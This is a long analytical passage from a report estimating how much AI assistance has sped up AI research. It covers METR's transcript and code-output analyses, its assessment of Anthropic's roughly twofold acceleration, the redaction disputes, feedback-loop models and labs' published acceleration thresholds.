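Transcripts of coding agent sessions are a more reliable record of how researchers use AI than memory. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of Anthropic's Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model read a compressed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful results without AI. METR compared this with the time the staff had spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to about 13, depending on the person.

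METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on uplift. The transcripts leave out work done without Claude Code and include work people would otherwise have skipped. For one staff member, this otherwise skipped work made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI in the sample METR checked. The language model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the 34 human estimates METR used to test it, and were usually too high. The method would also miss long periods spent reading an agent's output without typing, which would further inflate the estimated uplift.

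The person with the largest time saving had at least 2.3 main agents running at once on average, compared with 1.05 to 1.5 for the others. Running agents in parallel could really speed up work in a way that trials miss if developers do one task at a time. It could also encourage people to start less valuable tasks to keep the agents busy.

Epoch AI used a similar method on the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It looked at the changes each contributor finished on each day they contributed. On a small but growing share of those days, the changes would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. The growth suggests that AI is speeding developers up more, but the date of a finished change doesn't show how many days of work went into it or how valuable it was.

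### Anthropic's eightfold rise in code

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per day as they had in 2024. Anthropic's article reporting this also gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, but output per person was flat through 2024. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Even so, Kwa (2026) argues that it implies an uplift above 2. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who says some of his colleagues disagree, starts from a standard economic formula:

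research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

If code output rises by a factor of M and AI doesn't help with other work, such as thinking, writing and planning experiments, research output rises by a factor of M^β. The exponent β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa sets at one half. If M is 8, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.83.

The formula uses a fixed value for how easily code can replace other work, so Kwa also tries different values of this elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). A low σ means that extra code is of little use without more of everything else.

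| σ | Implied speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with σ because two effects offset each other. When σ is low, researchers move their time away from coding, so only an enormous speedup could have produced eight times as much code. That speedup also frees many hours for other work. When σ is high, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speedup is enough to produce the same increase. For values of σ near 1, the effects cancel almost exactly if code output has risen by a factor of e², about 7.4, which happens to be close to Anthropic's figure of 8.

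The result depends much more on β. The uplift is 1.9 if researchers spent 30% of their time coding before AI and 4.3 if they spent 70%. It exceeds 2 only if coding took more than a third of their time. Kwa says he is very uncertain about β and that a fuller analysis should vary it.

He also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as long per task, which is Kwa's rough central figure, real output has risen only by a factor of 4.4. The uplift is then between 1.84 and 2.08 in a version of his model where AI helps more with routine code than with important code.

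Low-value code could reduce the estimated uplift further. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush objects that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, real output has risen only about 2.5 times. The formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6. Even a huge uplift on a new task need not make the next model any better. In April 2026, for instance, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors in Anthropic's API a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make these fixes, which probably benefited customers.

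Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the second quarter. Kwa argues persuasively that a switch from concise human code to wordy AI code can't explain most of the rise after late 2025, because AI already wrote most of the code by then. The timing doesn't resolve Rush's point about value, because people are more tempted to take on marginal projects as code gets easier to produce. Kwa's model also assumes that people divide their time in the way that best advances research, but they may write extra code because it has become easy or fun.

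His own central estimate is about 2.5. Rush's figure and Kwa's simplest calculation give a range of 1.6 to 2.8 that is compatible with the code count, and other values of β would widen it.

### From faster tasks to faster research

A large speedup on some tasks has a smaller effect on everything a researcher does. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole workload speeds up by this factor:

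1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose AI speeds up 60% of the work tenfold. That part now takes 6% of the original time and the rest still takes 40%, so all the work gets done about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI finished its part instantly, the overall speedup would be only 2.5 times. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic already ran into it when its engineers began producing more code and human code review became a bottleneck.

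The share f is calculated from the time the work would take without AI. METR describes a researcher who spends four hours coding with Claude Code, which makes that work four times as fast, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same day's work would have taken 20 hours, 16 of them coding, so f is 0.8 and the uplift is 2.5. Mistakenly using coding's share of the time with AI, which is one half, would give an uplift of only 1.6.

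The formula also keeps the mix of tasks fixed, so it underestimates the gain for researchers who can replace slow work with fast work. In Kwa's simple model, making 60% of the work ten times as fast gives an uplift of 10^0.6, or about 4.

The compute bottleneck described earlier reduces the gain further. If progress depends on the square root of the product of labour and compute, quadrupling labour while compute stays fixed only doubles progress. Kwa cites a similar formula from Ryan Greenblatt, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. Under that formula, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research by a factor of 1.77, and doubling the speed of research requires an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa's estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was still well short of doubling its overall pace of progress.

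Faster research then raises only the part of the index's growth that comes from better methods, which is just over half in the first section's illustrative trend. The figures below use the square-root rule and assume that doubling research speed doubles the speed of efficiency progress.

| Uplift across all of a researcher's work | Speed of research | Acceleration factor of the index |
|---|---|---|
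| 1.4 | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.22 |
| 2.8 | 1.67 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.53 |
| 8.4 | 2.90 | 2.00 |

The survey medians of 1.4 to 2 would add only about 1.4 to 3.2 points a year to an index that already gains 14.8. That change would be too small to detect in half a year of ECI scores, which, as noted earlier, are consistent with gains of anywhere from 7 to 23 points a year. The exponents are also little more than educated guesses. METR (2026) calls the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in its economic model of AI research, and says laboratories could release more data to help estimate it.

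### Have discoveries sped up?

If AI makes researchers much more productive, they should make discoveries faster. In August 2026, METR gathered public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and optimisation to see whether the pace of discovery changed around January 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

It found a sharp rise only in cybersecurity, where the count is of newly disclosed security flaws.

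| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |

In the records, AI is credited with 15 of the 36 flaws in cURL and at least 18 of the 39 in OpenSSL, but with only 11% of those in Firefox and about 1% of Microsoft's. Some of the rise in disclosed flaws may come from people searching harder, since Anthropic alone pledged up to $100 million of model use to find and fix flaws. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited rose 10% in the first half of 2026, compared with 45% for all disclosed flaws, although attackers often take months to exploit a new one.

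Mathematics has probably sped up, but METR could not measure the speedup well. Mathematicians posted 743 new papers on combinatorics to the main preprint site in July 2026, up from 377 in January, but not every paper contains a discovery. AI also helped solve two problems and half of a third from well-known lists of open questions. Such lists are usually too short to show a trend within a year. The much longer list of problems posed by Paul Erdős shows more solutions in 2026, but also an earlier increase in 2024 that METR cannot explain.

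METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven records of progress in optimisation, the field most like the search for better AI algorithms. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 on fixed hardware, with no sign of a faster pace. An AI system cut the record time for training a small image classifier by about 23%, which is not unusual for that contest. The NanoGPT speedrun also includes AI contributions but shows no clear break in its trend.

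Seven flat records are weaker evidence than they seem, because some change so rarely that they were unlikely to show a change in trend by August. Gurobi, which makes optimisation software, publishes its speed gains once a year, and METR had no figure for 2026. The leading entry in a long-running compression contest had not changed since October 2023. Mathematicians have improved the theoretical limit on the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices only six times since 2010.

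Laboratories may also be keeping their best algorithms secret. Anthropic limits how much the public version of Claude Fable 5 helps develop frontier models, so outsiders may benefit less from AI than Anthropic's own researchers do.

The difference between fields may instead depend on how many easy discoveries are left. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) draws on the common complaint that AI picks only the low-hanging fruit, and compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. Developers of the chess engine Stockfish have spent years making the easy improvements, while large programs may still contain many flaws that nobody has looked for. If so, AI could cause a temporary burst of discoveries in one field without any lasting change in the pace of research.

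### Readings that would favour acceleration

All three views of AI progress predict that AI tools make researchers faster, so an uplift of 2 does little to distinguish them. Rising uplift alone isn't enough to distinguish them either. In the earlier example of steady progress, AI had to make the whole research effort about 1.5 times as productive each year to offset harder problems. The median uplift in the survey grew by about that factor between March 2025 and March 2026, but under the square-root rule, that growth makes the whole effort only about 1.2 times as productive. Progress could therefore slow while nearly every researcher reported a large gain.

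Under the same assumptions, uplift in value would have to grow more than 2.25-fold a year, for example from 2 to above 4.5, to favour acceleration over a steady pace. The evidence would be stronger if the same people answered the same questions each time, and if the gains spread from coding to choosing experiments and judging results. A clear upward bend in the optimisation records would also support acceleration, because those records measure results.

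Acceleration would look less likely if uplift in value levelled off while benchmark scores kept rising, or if optimisation records stayed flat for another year or two despite heavy use of agents. The flat records so far are only modest evidence. If records had an 80% chance of being flat under a steady trend, and a 50% chance under acceleration because laboratories keep methods secret, seeing flat records would lower the probability of acceleration from 50% to 38%. More lines of code, or larger time savings on tasks that people choose to give to AI, should barely change the estimate.

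These measurements are hard to reconcile with METR's later judgement that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for roughly 80% of the speedup. Under the uplift table's assumptions, AI would have to make researchers about six times as productive to have that effect. Either uplift at Anthropic rose far above the estimates from early and mid-2026, or scarce compute holds research back less than the square-root rule implies, or METR overestimated AI's effect.

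## Whether AI assistance has sped up progress inside the laboratories

METR reached its judgement about Anthropic by measuring how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models had risen, and then asking what had changed. It did not add up the time that AI saves each researcher, so it avoided the uncertain step of inferring faster progress from faster tasks. But the answer depends on which dates and models the analyst chooses, and outsiders can check only part of it because Anthropic kept most of the important evidence secret.

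### How to divide two slopes

Anthropic scores each of its models on the AECI. As with the public index, an analyst fits one straight line to the scores before a break date and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first.

Unreleased models have no launch date to plot. Brinsa explains that METR could instead use the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees, which puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline. From that day, a model can also help with the research that produces its successor.

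The choice of break date can greatly change the estimated acceleration. When Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave estimates for several break dates. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of about 1.9. With the break at Opus 4.6 (February 2026), it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of about 4.3.

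The higher figure is much less reliable because only two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview. Over two months, an error of 2 points in the last score changes the slope by 12 points a year, which shifts the factor by about 0.8. Over a full year, the same error shifts the factor by just over 0.1.

A short period after the break also can't distinguish a faster pace from a one-time jump. Suppose that models gain 15.5 points a year throughout, plus a single jump of 8 points soon after the break. The table divides the total gain since the break by the gain without the jump.

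| Time since the break | One-time jump of 8 points | Lasting rise to 1.9 times the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 1 year | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 2 years | 1.3 | 1.9 |

The two explanations are hard to tell apart after six months. But the effect of a jump fades as ordinary progress follows it, so later readings are more informative than the dramatic ones from April.

Anthropic publishes such estimates in system cards, the technical documents that accompany its models. Mowshowitz reports speedup estimates of 1.5 or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

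A lasting rise would give a factor of 1.9 a year after the break, while the jump in the table would give 1.5, at the very bottom of METR's 95% interval. METR also thought that the newer models made a lasting change more plausible. However, several jumps in quick succession would look the same as a lasting rise, and one year is too short to tell whether the jumps will continue.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

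METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents. Anthropic also showed them forecasts for a future model.

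Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it worked from the company's records and interviews with employees.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. Most project staff shared this view, but some disagreed.

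The AECI estimate of 1.9 has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa notes that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, it got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

Such assumptions matter most when benchmarks are nearly saturated, as Anthropic's increasingly are. If one analyst uses the logistic curve from earlier sections with k at 0.15, and another uses a curve based on the normal distribution with the same slope in the middle, both would count a rise from 50% to 60% as 2.7 index points. But a rise from 90% to 97% counts as 8.5 points on the logistic curve and only 6.4 on the other, so the first analyst would see growth a third faster in the same scores.

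If the figure were 1.1, Anthropic's progress would hardly have accelerated. The public scores are consistent with this, so the case for a doubling depends heavily on METR's other evidence.

METR got a factor of only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make part of the apparent acceleration behind the 1.9 an error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the comparison with their models may be misleading and the 1.4 would be less reason to doubt the 1.9.

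METR lists a slow baseline among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration. If Anthropic's normal pace before October 2025 was 20% faster than the scores suggest, the acceleration factor falls from 1.9 to 1.6. That would still be a large change, but there would be much less acceleration to attribute to AI.

The AECI also covers mainly tasks whose results are easy to check. Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define (*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*). AI research includes many messy tasks, such as deciding which experiment to run next.

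The estimate could also be too low. According to a German translation of METR's summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR saw evidence that some growth rates had recently risen further. The AECI has also sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the real world. If AI takes over more research tasks, the pace could increase again.

### Why faster compute growth is an unlikely cause

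METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Outsiders can check whether this claim is plausible, though they can't see the compute figures METR used.

Under the illustrative trend in the first section, a company would have to increase its training compute about 107-fold a year, instead of fivefold, to raise the index 1.9 times as fast through compute alone. Epoch AI's estimate of the growth in Anthropic's compute spending is only fourfold. Even if returns to compute were considerably better than the example assumes, it would be very hard to argue that compute alone explains the faster rise.

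Shifting compute to a better use, such as reinforcement learning, could speed up Anthropic's progress for a while even if total compute grew no faster. OpenAI made such a shift with GPT-5. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and a shift like this could have been one of them.

The same calculation shows why METR considered a large acceleration surprising. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the index rises 1.9 times as fast only if efficiency improves about 128-fold a year, 2.7 times its old speed. METR had expected diminishing returns and the dependence on compute to make such a change unlikely without a remarkable increase in some other input. AI labour is the obvious candidate, since Anthropic's human workforce can't have grown nearly enough to account for the difference alone.

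### How much of the speedup AI caused

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI accounts for 0.72 of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the baseline pace, and everything else accounts for 0.18. Without AI, Anthropic would then be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as in the baseline period.

The interviews offer some support for this guess. One researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now try many more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. Anthropic's staff know the work better than anyone outside the company, but they had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI.

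Employees also said, in informal Slack polls in October, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. According to The Indian Express, this was twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. They voted with emoji reactions, and METR treats the results as very weak evidence.

The polls are compatible with METR's conclusion. Under the square-root rule in the previous section, a twelvefold uplift would make research about 3.5 times as fast and the index rise 2.3 times as fast. If employees overestimated their uplift by a factor of 1.5, as the programmers in METR's first trial did, the true uplift would be eightfold and the index would rise about twice as fast. But the exponents in that rule are guesses, and people who answer quick polls may overestimate by much more than that.

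METR had criticised Anthropic for relying on such answers before, in a May 2026 review of the company's February risk report (METR, 2026). It found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the sample size, the wording of the questions and earlier research on how badly people judge their own uplift. It also thought the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

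That possibility looks much more serious after the November assessment. Employees told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it soon might.

Outside estimates from early 2026 suggest that AI's effect was much smaller then. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay published just before the Mythos announcement, estimated that AI had sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year.

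Under the square-root rule, the index would rise only about 1.14 times as fast even if the 1.6 applied to all of a researcher's work. So AI alone probably can't explain the first months of the acceleration, which fits METR's view that other causes mattered more in late 2025.

### The search for bottlenecks

METR looked for anything that might stop further progress within 12 months. It considered limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments, and data, and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in any of them.

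The compute-bottleneck argument predicts that researchers with faster tools will increasingly wait for chips. If METR is right, this won't happen at Anthropic for at least a year. But METR says its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it has little confidence in its current view. Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't judge how close the company is to any of these limits.

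### What Anthropic kept secret

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose only that Anthropic had done so and whether the conclusions depended on the redacted material. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence that METR saw but could not describe included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

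METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it. Even readers with full access to the evidence might therefore disagree about the size of the acceleration.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He said many of METR's conclusions match his own and that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

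His argument about rivals is reasonable for descriptions of particular methods. It is weaker for a summary figure such as the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, because rivals would learn little from the figure about how to achieve that gain, and it would help outsiders a great deal.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the private version added a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

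METR's independence has limits as well. It took no payment from Anthropic, but it received free tokens and depends on companies for access. It acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect that access. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. A second evaluator with the same access would make the estimate considerably more credible, though none of this shows that it is wrong.

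### Why the public index shows no similar rise

The record score on the public ECI rose by about 15 points a year in the first half of 2026, nearly the same as in 2025. If Anthropic's models used to gain 15.5 points a year and now improve 1.9 times as fast, they gain about 30 points a year. If a point means roughly the same on both indexes, that is about twice as fast as the public record is rising.

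Unreleased models, which the public index omits, explain part of the gap, but they can't explain it indefinitely. If internal models gain 30 points a year and released ones only 15, the delay before release must grow by about six months every year. Within a year or two, either the public index will rise faster or Anthropic will be holding models back much longer than it does now.

The rest may come from comparing one company with an industry. A company that starts 10 points behind the frontier and gains 30 points a year, while the frontier gains 15, needs eight months to catch up. Until then, its acceleration doesn't affect the record. This fits the public scores fairly well, since an OpenAI model held the record in December 2025 and an Anthropic model had taken it by June 2026.

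An overall trend can also accelerate when no single company's growth does. According to Todd, OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Their combined revenue grew faster as Anthropic's share increased, even if neither company's own growth rate changed. Similarly, an index of the best models can start to rise faster when a company whose models are improving faster takes the lead.

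Anthropic's earlier rate of 15.5 points a year is close to the public frontier's rate since September 2024. Unless Anthropic's early scores were too low, the gap between the two lines comes mainly from what happened afterwards rather than from the baseline.

### How much of the research AI does by itself

Anthropic also tracks automation directly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did the work under human supervision. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so any bias in how they judge Claude's work would affect the estimate.

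The share of work Claude does also doesn't show how much faster the work gets done. If Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace of progress, AI must also make people much faster at the work they still lead, as Anthropic's employees told METR it does.

Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may come close to automating all of it by the end of that year. The dates depend heavily on the shape of the curve. The share reaches 90% around the end of 2027 if it keeps growing by about 4 percentage points a month, but by about February 2027 if it follows an S-shaped curve through the same two figures. The last tasks may also be the hardest to automate, which would make both dates too early.

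OpenAI's account is less specific about pace. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company has built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that month that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

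These figures show that AI is doing more of the work at both companies, but they don't show whether OpenAI has accelerated as much as Anthropic, because automation may only make up for the problems getting harder.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

The most important question is whether the acceleration will reinforce itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (METR, July 2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss a model of whether feedback could be strong enough for that. The model's most uncertain part is the effect of better AI on algorithmic progress. The November assessment should have helped to measure this effect, but its estimates of algorithmic progress are redacted.

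We can still roughly estimate φr, the strength of the feedback in the second section's growth equation, from the public figures. If φr is below 1, feedback eventually speeds up efficiency progress by a factor of 1 / (1 − φr). If it is 1 or above, progress keeps accelerating. The table uses the illustrative trend and assumes that AI caused 80% of the acceleration and that the present rate has settled.

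| Acceleration of the index | Speedup of efficiency progress due to AI | Implied φr |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.6 |

All three values are higher than the 0.1 to 0.2 implied by Naam's calculation. His estimate could still be right for Anthropic if the acceleration was only 1.3 and AI caused a third of it, since φr would then be about 0.12. METR considers that combination unlikely.

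The table can't rule out runaway feedback. Its formula assumes a settled rate, which a runaway process never reaches, so it always gives a value below 1. If the pace is still rising, the true φr is higher than the table suggests. AI also helped researchers a little during the baseline period, which is another reason to think these values are too low.

The November findings therefore make weak feedback less likely, but they don't establish that the feedback is self-sustaining. Anthropic's models should gain about 30 AECI points in the year to October 2027 if their rate of improvement has settled, and about 56 if it rises by the same factor again. A 56-point gain would be evidence of self-sustaining feedback only if growth in compute and hiring had not also sped up, and if AI's share of the work had stopped rising.

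## What it would take to change one's mind

People who disagree about the pace of AI progress can test their views by writing down what each one predicts before the data arrive. They can then calculate how much a new result should change their minds, instead of judging its importance only after seeing it.

### Updating on one year of data

Suppose a forecaster considers three hypotheses about a capability index: it is still gaining 15 points a year, the pace has doubled to 30, or the pace has halved to 7.5. The measurement error in a year's gain is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The index then gains 24 points in a year.

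Under each hypothesis, the probability of that reading is proportional to exp(−d²/50), where d is the distance between the reading and the predicted gain. The forecaster multiplies each starting probability by this number and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Hypothesis | Predicted gain | Starting probability | exp(−d²/50) | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 15 | 50% | 0.198 | 45% |
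| Doubled | 30 | 25% | 0.487 | 55% |
| Halved | 7.5 | 25% | 0.004 | 0.5% |

The reading is about 46 times as probable at the steady pace as at half that pace, which nearly rules out a slowdown. But it is only 2.5 times as probable at double the steady pace as at the steady pace itself, so the forecaster is now almost undecided between those two.

A gain of just over 26 points would favour doubling over the steady pace by 10 to 1, and a gain below 19 would favour the steady pace by the same ratio. A slowdown is harder to detect because the gains predicted by halving and by the steady pace differ by only 7.5 points. The gain would have to be below 4 points to favour halving by 10 to 1. Even a gain of exactly 7.5 would leave a 39% chance that the pace was steady.

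More time helps a lot if the error comes from the first and last scores, because the error then stays the same size while the gap between the predictions grows. If the index gained another 24 points in the second year, the probability of a doubling would rise to 95%. A total of 48 points fits a pace 1.6 times the old one better than it fits any of the three hypotheses, but updating can only divide probability among the hypotheses on the list. If the forecaster had split the 25% for a doubling equally between 1.5 and 2 times the old pace, the probabilities after the first year would have been 43% for 1.5 times, 22% for 2 times and 35% for the steady pace.

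A second index adds little evidence if it uses the same benchmarks as the first. Suppose it also shows a gain of 24 points in the first year. That would raise the probability of a doubling from 55% to 75% if the two indexes' errors were independent, but only to 56% if the errors had a correlation of 0.9. Todd ran into this problem in May 2026, when Claude Mythos seemed to be on trend on Epoch AI's index but six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's. The Epoch AI figure was an outside estimate converted from Anthropic's own scores, so the two readings were not independent.

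Evidence should also change a forecaster's mind less if they expected it. If they thought a finding was 80% likely beforehand, it can raise the probability of any hypothesis by at most a quarter, for example from 40% to 50%. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, some forecasters sharply shortened their timelines. Zvi Mowshowitz asked them what else they had expected METR to find, and whether their views really depended on a few points on the AECI chart.

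### Thresholds fixed in advance

Three companies have published thresholds for faster AI progress, which help them decide when to strengthen their safeguards. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compare the wording:

- OpenAI's threshold is a model that brings about a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The faster pace must last for several months.
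- Anthropic's threshold is double the baseline pace, or two years of progress in one. It must be plausible that automated research caused a substantial part of the increase.
- Google DeepMind's threshold is AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" because of the model, with no number attached.

Anthropic illustrates its threshold with effective compute. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold a year, effective compute grows ninefold a year, and doubling that pace would mean 81-fold growth. Under the equation in the first section, this would double the yearly gain on an index. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough to reach the threshold.

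Anterola and colleagues argue that the OpenAI and Anthropic thresholds can require the same amount of extra progress, if "several months" means three. Three months at five times the usual pace brings 15 months of progress, and a year at twice the usual pace brings 24, so each brings 12 months more than usual. They therefore propose that all companies use the same threshold of at least five times the usual pace for at least three months.

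To test it, an analyst fits a line to a company's past index scores and calls its slope r₀. The current rate r is the gain between two of the company's record-setting models divided by the time between their releases:

r = (C_new − C_old) / (t_new − t_old)

The company crosses the threshold if r/r₀ is at least 5 and the two releases are at least three months apart. The period used for r₀ must stay fixed, because a moving baseline would hide a gradual acceleration.

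Anterola and colleagues applied this test to Claude Mythos Preview. The model scored 161 on Anthropic's index, 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier, a rate of about 43.6 points a year. The baseline rate, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was about 16.4 points a year. The new rate is about 2.7 times the baseline, well below the threshold of 5, which would have required a gain of about 30 points.

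Three months is long enough to detect a fivefold acceleration but too short to detect a doubling. Anthropic's models would gain about 4 points in three months at the old pace, 8 at double that pace and 20 at five times it. With an error of 5 points, only the fivefold gain would be clearly distinguishable from the old pace. A company could progress at four times its old pace for years without crossing the proposed threshold. Crossing it would be strong evidence of acceleration, but staying below it would be very weak evidence against a doubling.

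### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) shows that Anthropic's position changed within weeks, using documents the company filed before its planned stock market listing. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it admitted that this had already occurred and said it "may imminently meet" its threshold.

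In a review published three days later, METR called it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. Ajeya Cotra was more confident, concluding in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version of the report.

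On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day, it announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Both statements can be true because Anthropic's policy covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects.

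Safeguards triggered by a benchmark trend may come too late, because by the time the trend shows faster progress, researchers have already done the work that produced it. That is a good reason to include expectations, but including them means outsiders can't check the decision. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it redacted its forecasts from METR's report.

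The choice of baseline makes the dispute harder to settle. Anthropic's policy compares current progress with both the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much and the progress the company would now expect without AI's help. If METR's central estimates are right and its baseline counts as progress without AI, the present pace is 1.9 times the old one. But other causes alone would have raised the pace to about 1.2 times its old level, so the present pace is only about 1.6 times what Anthropic would now achieve without AI. Both figures are below 2, but the uncertainty is large enough that either true value could be above it.

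Anthropic's announcement, METR's estimate and Cotra's conclusion also share much of their evidence, so counting them as three independent findings would be the same mistake as counting two indexes built from the same benchmarks separately. The announcement does add Anthropic's private forecasts, but Anthropic is about to sell shares, which gives it reason both to disclose risks early and to advertise rapid progress.

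### Readings that would favour each side

For each indicator, the table gives a reading that would suggest acceleration and one that would suggest deceleration. Anthropic proposed the thresholds marked with its name, and Anterola and colleagues proposed those marked with theirs. The other thresholds are this report's suggestions, based on the illustrative calculations in this and earlier sections, and nobody has tested them.

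| Indicator | Favours acceleration | Favours deceleration | Main rival explanation | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark saturation | Scores rise from 10% to 90% in 16 months or less | The same rise takes almost 4 years | Narrower tests, better harnesses | Matched tests from several different years |
| Public capability index | More than 26 points in a year | Fewer than 19 points in two years | A one-time jump, changes in release delays | 1 year for a doubling, 2 for a halving |
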